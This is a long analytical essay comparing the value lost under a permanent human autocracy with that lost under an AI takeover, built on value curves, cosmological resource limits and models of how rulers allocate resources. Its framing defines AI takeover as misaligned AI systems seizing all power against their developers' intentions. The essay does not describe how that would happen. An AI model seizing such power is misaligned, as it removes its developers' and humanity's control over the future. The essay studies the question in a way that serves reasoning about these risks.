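# How the Value of Resources Affects the Comparison of Human Autocracy and AI Takeover

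## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

Human autocracy and AI takeover are two ways most people could permanently lose any say over the future. In a human autocracy, one person or a very small group gains lasting control of the world and its future resources. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. Either would put one ruler in charge of everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, which is about 20 billion galaxies on current cosmology. The question is how much of the good those galaxies could have supported would be lost under one selfish human, and how much would be lost under one misaligned AI (an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended).

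Human autocracy and AI takeover could each cause the loss of all the value that resources could provide, but it isn't obvious that either would. A selfish person who owns everything might run out of personal uses for it and give a few million galaxies to relatives or a favourite religion. An AI with strange goals might keep some concern for people as a by-product of its training. The central quantity is therefore the valued share, which is the fraction of reachable resources that a ruler devotes to ends that people other than the ruler would value. The evaluator is the person who judges what those ends are worth, and their moral view decides what counts as value. Two evaluators can agree about everything a ruler will do and still disagree by many orders of magnitude about how much the world has lost.

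### Where the comparison comes from

People were arguing about the two outcomes in online forum threads by about 2023. Davidson (2025) treated the question more fully in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note that the organisation Forethought released that January. He tentatively leaned towards AI takeover being less bad, mostly because of what he expected each kind of ruler to want.

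Davidson compared the average human who would actually seize power with the average AI that would, and neither need be typical of its group. The comparison assumes a takeover has happened, so it leaves out the odds of each kind of takeover. Anyone deciding which takeover to work against needs those odds too, since a worse outcome that is a tenth as likely may deserve less effort. He also framed the question as how well each ruler would use the "cosmic endowment", meaning all the resources in reach, but he put no numbers on it.

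The human case is more extreme than an ordinary coup. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a world where a handful of people make every important decision about the future. Hadshar notes that no institution today has that much power, so even someone who seized the most powerful government on Earth could fall far short of it. She treats AI takeover as a separate problem, but says some of the same dynamics could lead to either.

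### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Measuring the value lost in a takeover requires a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The paper places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

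A future has value $p$, between 0 and 1, if the evaluator finds it exactly as good as a gamble with probability $p$ of the best feasible future and probability $1-p$ of extinction. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

This is a useful check on the results of the later arithmetic. An evaluator who gives an autocrat's future a value of 0.05 has to prefer a 6% chance of the best feasible future, with a 94% chance of extinction, to that autocrat's rule. Many people would refuse that gamble. For them, either 0.05 is too low or their reaction to the gamble is a poor guide to what they value.

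The scale works only for people who can rank any two gambles and whose rankings satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory (for example, if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C). Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many non-consequentialists can meet these conditions, because a person can rank outcomes without thinking it is always right to bring about the best one. The scale excludes people who find some outcomes incomparable.

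Values below 0 are possible, since a ruler who inflicts suffering on a large enough scale could be worse than extinction. An AI takeover does not automatically score 0, even if it kills every human. If the AI went on to fill galaxies with minds whose lives the evaluator considers good, those minds would count as a valuable successor.

### The steps of the estimate

Let $r$ be the fraction of the reachable universe that the ruler's civilisation actually gets to, $s$ the valued share of what it gets to, and $q$ the quality of use, running up to 1 for the best use anyone could make of the same resources. Multiplying them gives the resources well used, as a fraction of the most there could be:

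$$x = r \times s \times q$$

The evaluator's value curve, $v$, then converts resources well used, $x$, into the value of the future, $V = v(x)$. The curve runs from $v(0)=0$ to $v(1)=1$, where the upper endpoint assumes that the best feasible future puts practically everything in reach to the best use.

The value of a future depends heavily on the shape of the curve in between. Value is linear if it doubles whenever the resources well used double. It is diminishing if it grows more slowly than that, with or without a ceiling. It is saturating if it has a ceiling so low that a small part of the reachable universe is enough to get close to it. Suppose a ruler reaches everything ($r=1$), leaves 5% to ends that others value ($s=0.05$) and lets those others use it perfectly ($q=1$). Then $x$ is 0.05. A linear evaluator puts this future at 0.05, a loss of 95% of the possible value. An evaluator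 whose curve nearly levels off after the first thousand galaxies puts it close to 1. If the ruler never leaves the solar system, $r$ is close to 0, so generosity at home makes almost no difference to a linear evaluator.

Setting $q$ to 1 for both rulers keeps the arithmetic simple. If value is linear in resources, this does little harm to the comparison, because any $q$ the two rulers share multiplies both answers equally and cancels in the ratio. It is still a large simplification. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, with the very best uses far better than almost all others, so a galaxy of free and contented people might produce only a small fraction of the value it could have. In one of their toy models, value is the product of several independent factors, each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. With five factors, the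 product averages about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034.

The two rulers may also have different values of $q$. The galaxies an autocrat gives away might go to recognisably human projects of middling quality, while an AI's might go to something close to ideal, or to something that resembles what people want but lacks what they value about it. If value is not linear in resources, even a common $q$ no longer cancels, because for an evaluator with a low ceiling, more galaxies can make up for wasteful use.

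The valued share $s$ depends on another curve, the ruler's utility curve, which gives the ruler's own satisfaction as a function of resources and determines how the ruler divides them. It is easy to confuse with the value curve, because both are functions of resources and both may flatten, but the value curve measures how much the evaluator values those resources. If the ruler's satisfaction levels off after one galaxy while the evaluator's value is linear, a person who uses the ruler's curve in the last step will conclude that the remaining galaxies hardly matter, when they hold nearly all the value at stake. Using the evaluator's curve to predict the ruler's choices leads to a different error. The ruler will be expected to keep wanting every additional galaxy, and the estimate of $s$ will be far too low.

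### The size of the reachable universe

The figure of 20 billion galaxies comes from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). The expansion of space limits how many galaxies we can affect. Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the gaps between groups are growing at an accelerating rate. If a galaxy is distant enough, light leaving Earth today will never reach it, because the space between them expands too fast for the light to cross. The boundary beyond which this happens, which cosmologists call the event horizon, is now about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything inside it the affectable universe.

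That is much less than astronomers can see. Long-exposure pictures like the Hubble Deep Field consist mostly of galaxies that now lie beyond the horizon, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). We see them by light that left them long ago, and we will never see them as they are today. Ord estimates that anything leaving Earth could still affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies now observable. He multiplies the volume inside the horizon by an estimate of the density of galaxies, which gives 17.5 billion reachable galaxies, and rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain.

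The estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies assumes travel at close to the speed of light. A spacecraft travelling at a constant fraction of that speed covers the same fraction of the distance. The volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of that distance, so at a tenth of light speed it could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. An earlier paper, *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), gives lower totals for self-copying probes. The table compares its figures with those from applying Ord's cube rule to 20 billion galaxies.

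| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached at constant speed (cube rule) | Galaxies reached by launching once and coasting, bright galaxies only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | not calculated |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | 10 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | 19 billion | 4.1 billion |

The gap has two main causes. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord counts 400 billion of all kinds. They also assume that probes get a single push and then coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. At half the speed of light, this roughly halves the distance a probe can cover, which cuts the reachable volume to roughly an eighth. Ord assumes that spacecraft maintain their speed, either with continuous thrust or by stopping to relaunch.

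The total amount of resources hardly matters to a linear evaluator, because the same physical limits constrain the best feasible future, so a 5% share is worth 5% of that future's value whatever the total is. The total matters more to an evaluator whose value curve flattens at some absolute size, because it determines how many galaxies a given share contains.

One ruler might be able to hold all this. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launching probes at every galaxy in their count would take no more than about six hours of the Sun's output, given a 30-gram payload that can copy itself on arrival and a swarm of solar collectors made by dismantling Mercury. Because the probes fly straight to their targets, as few as two steps might separate home from the farthest colony, which they think would make the colonies easier to control from the centre. But Ord worries that, over the billions of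 years a civilisation on this scale has to last, its values could drift until very different aims had replaced the original ones. Comparing the two rulers by their shares assumes that their early decisions last.

Ord's limits also depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the "dark energy" that accelerates the universe's expansion stays constant. If it varies only modestly, the results are similar, but if the acceleration does not last, the limits may not hold at all. Ord also leaves out alien civilisations, which might already occupy part of the territory. Finally, the number of galaxies is only a rough measure of resources, because dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up 98% of all matter and nobody knows how to use either.

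Because the universe is expanding, delay also reduces the resources we can reach, though slowly. By Ord's figures, about three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. The loss would take some 150 billion years to be practically complete, leaving only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group. Ord (2020) had already concluded in *The precipice* that the proportion lost is what matters, and that it gives little reason to rush.

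Delay seems to matter even less when compared with changes in the valued share. For a linear evaluator, raising the share from 5% to 6% would justify losing a sixth of the reachable universe, which corresponds to a wait of nearly a billion years, provided nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Slow travel is a more serious mistake than delay. Under the cube rule, a ruler who expands at 80% of light speed instead of 99% loses nearly half the galaxies.

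### Shares counted in galaxies and stars

Percentages of the reachable universe are hard to picture, and small ones are easy to dismiss, so the last column below converts them to numbers of stars. Assuming about 100 billion stars per galaxy, 20 billion galaxies hold about $2 \times 10^{21}$ stars. This is near the low end of Ord's range of $10^{21}$ to $10^{23}$, so the numbers in that column could be too small by a factor of up to 50.

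| Share of the reachable universe | Galaxies | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 billion | $10^{20}$ |
| 1% | 200 million | $2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| One millionth | 20,000 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| One billionth | 20 | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| One 20-billionth | 1 | $10^{11}$ |
| 5 parts in $10^{22}$ | a speck of one | 1 |

The web essay *If the stars were given out today* uses the same round numbers to divide the stars among living people in proportion to their wealth. Each dollar of wealth would entitle its owner to about 4.4 million stars, and people worth less than $10,000 would still get an average of about 3% of a Milky Way each. A ruler could give people far less than that and still leave everyone with enough by present standards. One billionth of the reachable universe, split equally among 8 billion people, would give each person 250 stars.

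The bottom row is about the size of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. They describe a society of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to live more or less as they like, with war gone and Earth's nature restored, and they treat it as confined to our solar system. A linear evaluator has to value this society at roughly 5 parts in $10^{22}$ of the best feasible future, and so would give it up for any greater chance of that future, even if the alternative were extinction. For an evaluator whose value curve has a ceiling, Moorhouse and MacAskill's own illustrative figure for the same fraction is 0.8.

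## Choosing how value grows with resources

The evaluator's value curve determines whether common-sense utopia is worth 5 parts in $10^{22}$ of the best feasible future or 0.8 of it. Four shapes cover most positions people take: linear value, logarithmic value, value with a ceiling on the universe as a whole, and value with a ceiling on the difference humanity makes. The two kinds of ceiling can give answers that differ by twenty orders of magnitude.

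### Linear value

$$v(x) = x$$

On the linear curve, each region of space adds to the total independently of what happens in other regions. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this separability and point out that at large scales only linear views have it. Separability is the best argument for the linear curve. If a planet of flourishing people is good, it's hard to see why a similar planet a billion light years away would make it less good, since the people on the first planet get just as much out of their lives either way.

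Seth Herd made a similar point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked whose good would count for less than other people's if the good of everyone were not a plain sum.

The drawback is that very large achievements become negligible. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, so stopping there would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

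Linear here means linear in resources, not in the number of people. At Tremlett's symposium, a forum user called OscarD offered total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, as a linear view and average utilitarianism as a non-linear one. MacAskill replied that average utilitarianism is roughly linear too, as long as one possible being could keep turning resources into wellbeing at a constant rate. If that being received all the resources, average wellbeing would rise in proportion to them.

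Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, doubted the whole framing. He assumed that extra resources bring smaller and smaller gains when the population is fixed. MacAskill thought this was certainly true with current technology, but that it might not be with indefinite life extension, if a person's wellbeing is proportional to the number of happy years they live. The curve therefore depends on what resources can eventually make possible as well as on the evaluator's view of population ethics.

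Value could even grow faster than resources. Tyler John, another participant, mentioned holistic views, on which a whole arranged in the right way is worth more than its parts. Moorhouse and MacAskill set this kind of growth aside because it would justify accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

### The gambles that count against linearity

On the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, the value assigned to an outcome determines which gambles are better than it, so a linear evaluator must accept some startling ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On the linear curve, the gamble is better by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{16}$. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) raises the chance of success to 0.1%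 and still finds that common sense prefers the guarantee, however good the alternative might be. At the symposium, MacAskill considered a chance of one in $10^{22}$ and said that accepting such gambles seemed to him the worst of all the problems with classical utilitarianism.

The problem with odds like these may be the tiny probabilities rather than linear value. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a minute chance of an astronomically good outcome to a decent outcome for certain, and someone could reject fanaticism while still thinking that value grows linearly with resources. At Tremlett's symposium, John put roughly this point to MacAskill and asked whether he would still object if the outcomes were certain. MacAskill answered with a choice that involves no tiny probabilities, between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20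 times the size.

A linear evaluator values that gamble at $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ utopias, twice the guarantee. To turn it down, an evaluator has to think that 20 utopias are worth less than ten times as much as one. A rule for ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't justify turning it down, because 10% isn't small.

One way to resist is to combine a linear curve with a ban on fanatical gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this is possible because the curve ranks outcomes without settling how anyone should act. For example, a person might think it wrong to stake everyone's lives without their consent, even on a better prospect. But the ban covers only choices, so a linear evaluator who has no influence over the result must still hope that the world faces the gamble rather than the guarantee. Many people would hope for the reverse.

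Lukas Gloor's comment at Tremlett's symposium is a stronger objection to the case against linearity. Common-sense utopia appeals to him because it gives existing people a future, and most of them have no goals that require a galaxy's resources. Both of the gambles described so far would very probably kill everyone now alive. Someone may refuse them to protect those eight billion people, without having any view on whether value levels off. If Gloor is right, people should be less reluctant to gamble when everyone now alive would be safe whatever the outcome.

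It's also possible that intuitions about such numbers are worthless. Herd thought that when intuition and logic conflict in extreme cases, intuition is usually wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention studies in which the amount people will pay for a charitable programme barely changes with its scale, which is some evidence for distrusting these intuitions. But the objection is much stronger against intuitions about $10^{22}$ than against intuitions about 20. People can imagine the difference between a village and a town 20 times its size, and judging MacAskill's smaller gamble requires nothing harder than that.

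MacAskill still did not endorse a ceiling. He told the symposium that views with diminishing value are "also really problematic" and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

### Logarithmic value

$$v(x) = \frac{\ln(1 + x/k)}{\ln(1 + 1/k)}$$

Here $k$ is the scale at which the curve starts to bend. Well above $k$, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, and value has no upper limit. Suppose $k$ is one solar system's share of the reachable universe. Going from one solar system to the whole reachable universe takes about 71 doublings, and each adds about 1.4% of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.014 and a flourishing Milky Way 0.52.

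A logarithmic function with this $k$ is appealing because it is moderate. A galaxy is worth far more than a solar system, but losing all the other galaxies is not nearly as bad as losing everything. Someone who values resources this way would also turn down MacAskill's gamble, since 20 utopias are worth only 4.4 times as much as one.

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think curves of this sort share almost all the problems of views with a ceiling while keeping the fanaticism of views without one. The charge of fanaticism seems weaker than it looks, because physics limits the prizes. In principle a logarithmic evaluator would accept any tiny chance of a large enough prize, but Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the value at stake in any decision is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. If the reachable universe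 is the largest prize, this evaluator would never give up a guaranteed utopia for less than a 1.4% chance of that prize. They would take a 2% chance, though, which many people would still find reckless.

A bigger problem is that nothing determines $k$, which sets where the curve starts to bend. Moving that point from one solar system to one galaxy lowers the value of common-sense utopia from 0.014 to about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The moderate answers depend as much on the choice of $k$ as on the logarithm, and the evaluator has given up separability to get them.

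### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Some arguments for a ceiling come from decision theory rather than from intuitions about utopia. Forethought mentions the St Petersburg paradox, a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so an evaluator whose value has no upper limit should pay any price to play. At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen added, and MacAskill agreed, that the axioms of expected utility theory require a bounded utility function when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

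These arguments show at most that there is a ceiling on value somewhere. It could be so far above anything humanity could achieve that the curve is practically straight over the range that matters. A physical limit on resources is not this kind of ceiling, because it determines where a linear curve stops, at $x = 1$, without bending the curve before then. For example, Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the volume humanity could reach in the next 100,000 years could store at most $10^{134}$ bits of information.

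Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural place for a ceiling is on the value of the entire universe, including everything outside our reach. Let $W$ be the value that exists elsewhere, $H$ the most that humanity could add, and $f$ an increasing function with an upper limit. Humanity's value curve is then the rise in $f$ that its contribution brings about, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$v(x) = \frac{f(W + xH) - f(W)}{f(W + H) - f(W)}$$

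They argue that this curve is linear in practice. The observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite, so the whole very probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity's actions therefore change the total value only slightly. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so an evaluator who believes in this ceiling should act almost exactly like one who doesn't.

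The effect appears in a simple function, $f(w) = w/(w+B)$, where $B$ is the amount of value at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. If the value elsewhere is a thousand times what humanity could add and $B$ is much smaller than either, using 5% of the reachable universe well is worth 0.05005, compared with 0.05 on the linear curve. If there's nothing of value elsewhere and $B$ is one solar system's worth, the same 5% is worth almost 1.

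But the result depends on how the curve approaches its ceiling. Take $f(w) = 1 - e^{-w/B}$ instead, where $B$ again sets how soon the curve levels off. The value elsewhere then cancels out:

$$v(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-xH/B}}{1 - e^{-H/B}}$$

With this function, the shape of humanity's curve is the same no matter how many alien civilisations there are. If $B$ is one solar system's worth, the curve levels off almost at once, however crowded the universe is. The hyperbolic tangent, Forethought's example of a function with a ceiling, behaves the same way once the value elsewhere is well past the bend. The curve is straight when humanity's contribution is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes, and a large total elsewhere ensures this only for some functions.

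A narrower version of the argument still holds. If $B$ is small and the value elsewhere is huge, the universe's value is already so close to its ceiling that nothing humanity does could noticeably raise it. So someone who believes that the universe is crowded and that our future matters a lot has to assume a much higher ceiling. Humanity's contribution is then small compared with $B$, and the curve is nearly straight for all these functions.

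The assumption about aliens is more fragile. Nobody has found an alien civilisation, and the case for them rests on the size of the universe. Suppose an evaluator uses $w/(w+B)$, with $B$ at one solar system, and assigns a 1% chance that nothing of value exists elsewhere. If the universe is otherwise empty, humanity could raise total value from zero almost to the ceiling of 1. If it already contains a thousand times humanity's maximum, humanity could add only about $5 \times 10^{-28}$. Even after multiplying by 1%, the empty case outweighs the crowded one by a factor of around $10^{25}$. This evaluator should therefore act more or less as if humanity were alone, which means that value saturates for them.

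Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, raised a related worry at Tremlett's symposium. He thought non-linear views might endorse egoism, or give far too much priority to the beings whose moral status is most certain. The mechanism looks much the same. If each additional being counts for less, any one being counts for most in scenarios where few others matter, so those scenarios dominate the decision.

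If the universe is infinite and the value elsewhere in it is infinite, $f$ is already at its limit, so humanity's contribution changes nothing and the formula for $v$ becomes zero divided by zero. The evaluator then needs a theory of infinite value before the question about curves makes sense.

Forethought also objects to counting distant value at all. Under this ceiling, the best action today can depend on how well ancient societies or alien civilisations fared, which Forethought considers absurd. For example, an archaeological discovery could change which decision about Earth's future is best. The obvious remedy is to ignore everything humanity can't affect, which leads to the last of the four curves.

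### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

$$v(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-x/c}}{1 - e^{-1/c}}$$

This curve counts only the value humanity adds, so it levels off regardless of what exists elsewhere in the universe. The constant $c$ sets how quickly it does so, and setting $c$ to about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ gives common-sense utopia the illustrative value of 0.8. Two such utopias would be worth 0.96 and three would be worth 0.992, so nearly all the value is available within three star systems.

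Value saturates in practice only if its ceiling is low. At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen asked why it should matter that a curve flattens, provided it does so high enough up. MacAskill accepted the point in principle, but he thought people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, and that those intuitions put it so low that a utopia confined to the solar system would already be more than halfway to it. If it took ten billion galaxies to approach the ceiling, the gambles would be about as troubling as they are for someone who values resources linearly, and the belief in a ceiling would lose its main support.

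The best argument for the low ceiling is therefore that it matches what most people feel about common-sense utopia. Its main drawback is that it violates stochastic dominance, a very weak principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to produce that much or more, and for some level it is more likely to. Anyone who wants more value should prefer the dominant option, however cautious they are.

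In this example, the unit of value is a common-sense utopia, and there's a 50% chance that aliens beyond our reach have built one. Humanity has two options. The middle columns show what humanity adds and the resulting total.

| | Aliens have built nothing | Aliens have built one utopia | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | adds 1, total 1 | adds 1, total 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Bold option | adds 3, total 3 | adds 0, total 1 | 1 or 3 |

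Each total in the last column has a 50% chance. Either option may leave the universe with one utopia. Otherwise, the safe option leaves it with two and the bold option with three, so the bold option dominates. But an evaluator who puts a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes assigns 0.8 to the safe option and half of 0.992, or about 0.5, to the bold option. They choose the safe option, even though the bold option gives the universe clearly better prospects.

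The example is simple because the bold option succeeds exactly when the aliens have failed, but that link isn't essential. If an evaluator's uncertainty about the value elsewhere is wide enough, and very large totals are probable enough, even an independent 10% chance of 20 utopias can dominate one guaranteed utopia.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, examine the same pattern in individuals. In one of their examples, Jon can join the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six extra people and 14 will still die. If it's mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who cares only about the difference he makes would hope for the severe landslide. Greaves and colleagues argue that this hope doesn't seem to come from pure benevolence, since a purely benevolent person always prefers the better outcome, and they call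 it morally inappropriate in Jon's case. They don't condemn every preference for making a difference, but they find that people who are also risk-averse about the difference they make can collectively defeat the good they are trying to promote.

The same thing could happen between civilisations. Imagine a thousand of them, each offered MacAskill's gamble independently. If all refuse, there will be a thousand utopias. If all accept, about 900 will die out and the other 100 or so will each have 20 utopias' worth of value, or around 2,000 in total. With so many independent gambles, the total would almost certainly fall between 1,400 and 2,600. An evaluator who cares how much flourishing the universe contains therefore has a good reason to hope that all of them accept. Someone who still objects because about 900 civilisations would die out is objecting to adding up value rather than to risk.

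The essay *Better difference-making views* suggests, as one possible repair, comparing the options' worst totals with each other and their best totals with each other, instead of comparing the options state by state. In the example, doing nothing would leave a total of 0 or 1. After sorting, the safe option adds one utopia to each total, while the bold option adds one to the worse total and two to the better. The evaluator now prefers the bold option, so the violation is gone.

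The repair also seems to remove most of the reason for having the ceiling. Suppose the evaluator's uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere is spread smoothly over a range far wider than anything humanity could add. After sorting, a 10% chance of 20 utopias raises nearly every point in that range by about two utopias, while a guaranteed utopia raises it by one. The evaluator therefore takes the gamble, just as a linear evaluator would. *Better difference-making views* also considers no longer treating "do nothing" as the special point of comparison, but in most such versions the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available.

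Low ceilings on value cause further problems when a future contains suffering as well as flourishing. Which problems arise depends on whether the evaluator counts goods and bads separately or together.

### Whether repeated lives add less value

Value might level off because additional lives would be too similar to existing ones, which is a more concrete reason than a ceiling on value. At Tremlett's symposium, David Manheim asked whether many nearly identical lives are worth less than the same number of very different ones. If they are, a limited number of people could account for most of the possible value. OscarD connected this with Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, which discusses whether a civilisation might run out of objectively interesting things to do.

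How soon that would happen depends on how similar two lives must be before one counts as a repeat. In a deliberately unrealistic upper estimate, Sandberg and Manheim turn the whole mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings into human bodies and get $4 \times 10^{40}$ people. Twenty billion such galaxies would hold about $10^{51}$ people. Just 170 independent yes-or-no traits have more combinations than that, so in principle all of them could be different. The hundred billion people of common-sense utopia could cover every combination of about 36 such traits. Value would therefore saturate at the scale of a solar system only if an evaluator treated people who differ in many ways as near-repeats.

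Even then, we can judge diversity across the whole cosmos. If a life is worth less because others like it exist, it's not clear why their distance should matter. In a large enough universe, lives much like ours may already exist in places we'll never reach. Humanity would then add relatively few lives to an enormous number, and under many ways of discounting repeats, the value it adds would again grow almost linearly with its resources.

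An evaluator could answer that variety matters because people enjoy encountering it, so only lives that can come into contact should be compared. The expansion of space will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. If the variety in each isolated group is assessed separately, twice as many groups have twice the value, and value grows linearly with resources at the largest scales. The diversity argument therefore supports saturation only for someone who values variety across the whole reachable universe and disregards similar lives beyond it.

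### Finding the curve that fits a person's judgements

Anyone can test which curve their own judgements imply, provided the questions exclude the distractions that Gloor and others identified. Suppose everyone now alive will have a long and good life whatever happens, and only what comes after them is uncertain. "Extinction" means there are no later generations. Every future being compared uses its resources perfectly and contains no suffering. Nobody has to choose anything, so the question is only which prospect to hope for.

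A guaranteed future can be compared with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. The table shows, for three of the curves, what chance of the best feasible future would make the two equally good.

| Guaranteed future | Linear | Logarithmic, bending at one solar system | Low ceiling on humanity's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 5 in $10^{22}$ | 1.4% | 80% |
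| A flourishing Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 52% | almost 100% |
| One billion flourishing galaxies | 5% | 94% | almost 100% |

The last row matters most for comparing rulers because it's the same size as a 5% valued share. In that row, MacAskill's gamble becomes a choice between a billion galaxies for certain and a 10% chance of all 20 billion. A linear evaluator prefers the gamble, and the other two prefer the guarantee. Some people will refuse the gamble when the guarantee is a single solar system but accept it when the guarantee is a billion galaxies. Their curve bends early and then straightens out, so none of the three columns describes them, and it would be a mistake to judge a ruler's share by their answer about common-sense utopia.

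The table leaves out a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, because the answers such a ceiling gives depend on what else exists. Readers can test whether they hold this view by imagining that astronomers discover a trillion trillion flourishing civilisations beyond our reach, then answering again. If their answers move sharply towards the linear column, they have been putting a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. If their answers stay near 80% and 100%, they have been putting it on the difference humanity makes, and should look again at the safe and bold options. If they prefer the bold one, their judgements conflict and they must give up at least one.

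People can easily give answers that no curve could produce. Someone might feel that common-sense utopia is worth a 30% chance of the best feasible future, and later, thinking about the 19 billion galaxies left over, judge that a billion galaxies are worth a 10% chance. But a billion galaxies have room for the utopia many times over, so they can't be worth less than it, and the person has to revise whichever answer they trust less.

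## Estimating the share under a human autocrat

An autocrat might leave none, 5%, or nearly all of the reachable universe for other people's goals, depending on the autocrat's utility curve.

### How the ruler's wants set the share

Let $x$ now be the number of galaxies the ruler keeps for selfish ends and $y$ the number he gives to ends that other people value, with 20 billion in total. He does best by giving galaxies away as long as he would rather give the next one than keep it. He stops when he values both uses of the next galaxy equally, and if that never happens, he gives away all of them or none.

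The table works this out for four rulers. The formulas are illustrations, and nobody has measured a real ruler's curve.

| Ruler's utility | Galaxies kept | Galaxies given away | Valued share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 \ln x + 0.05 \ln y$ | 19 billion | 1 billion | 5% |
| $\ln x + 0.001y$ | 1,000 | all but 1,000 | 99.999995% |
| $x + 0.001y$ | 20 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $x + 1{,}000 \ln y$ | all but 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 parts in 100 million |

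For the first ruler, the next galaxy is worth $0.95/x$ if he keeps it and $0.05/y$ if he gives it away. These are equal when $x$ is 19 times $y$, so he gives away 5% however much he owns. The second ruler gets $1/x$ from the next galaxy he keeps and 0.001 from each one he gives away, so he keeps 1,000 and gives away the rest. The third always values a kept galaxy a thousand times as much as a gift, so he gives nothing. The fourth gets $1{,}000/y$ from his next gift, which is more than he gets from keeping a galaxy as long as $y$ is below 1,000, so he gives away 1,000 and keeps the rest.

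Knowing that a ruler is "mostly selfish" therefore gives us very little help in estimating the share. The second and third rulers care about gifts equally, yet the second gives away almost everything and the third gives nothing. A ruler's behaviour with fewer resources can also mislead. The second ruler gave nothing until he owned 1,000 galaxies, while the fourth, at the same stage, gave away everything he had.

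The second ruler gives away at least half the universe under a wide range of assumptions. He would still give away half if the weight he puts on gifts fell from 0.001 to one ten-billionth. The speed at which his selfish wants fade hardly matters either. Suppose that when he already keeps $x$ galaxies, the next one is worth $x^{-\eta}$ to him. A higher $\eta$ means that his wants fade faster, and the logarithm corresponds to $\eta = 1$. With the original weight of 0.001, he keeps $1{,}000^{1/\eta}$ galaxies, which is about 32 when $\eta$ is 2 and a million when it is 0.5. He keeps half the universe only if $\eta$ falls to about 0.3.

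Economists who estimate $\eta$ from people's saving, risk-taking and reported happiness mostly get values between 1 and 2. With values in that range, a ruler with any steady concern for others would give away nearly everything. But the estimates are based on ordinary incomes and on goods people can buy today, so they can't account for desires that only someone who owned galaxies could satisfy.

### Whether selfish wants run out

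The hopeful view is that selfish wants fade quickly and altruistic ones slowly, so a rich enough person ends up spending mostly on altruism. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill express this with the function

$$U(x, y) = f(x) + y$$

where $f$ flattens as $x$ grows while each extra unit of $y$ adds the same amount. The second ruler is an example. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument for a limited conclusion, which is that most resources will go to whichever wants fade most slowly. They add that those wants need not be altruistic.

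Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, disputed the hopeful view in the comments on Davidson's note. He thinks it is more or less a myth that people satisfy their basic needs and then turn to altruism, because their idea of a basic need keeps growing. Calling air conditioning a necessity in a hot country would have seemed absurd two hundred years ago, and a billionaire today may feel that he needs staff to clean his mansion. Barnett suggested that people get logarithmic utility from wealth, so each extra dollar benefits them less but they always want more. He has also said it isn't obvious that people now are more altruistic than their much poorer ancestors, measured by the share of income they give to charity, though he considers the question open.

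The logarithm alone can't support Barnett's conclusion. The second ruler's selfish wants follow exactly this curve, so he is never satisfied, but he still gives away all but 1,000 galaxies because he values giving the rest away more than keeping them. Barnett also needs the altruistic wants to fade at about the same rate, which would make the autocrat like the first ruler. The two sides disagree about whether a ruler who has already created a billion flourishing galaxies would care as much about the next one. Barnett's observation about charity bears on this, since a person whose wants all fade at the same rate gives away the same fraction at every level of wealth.

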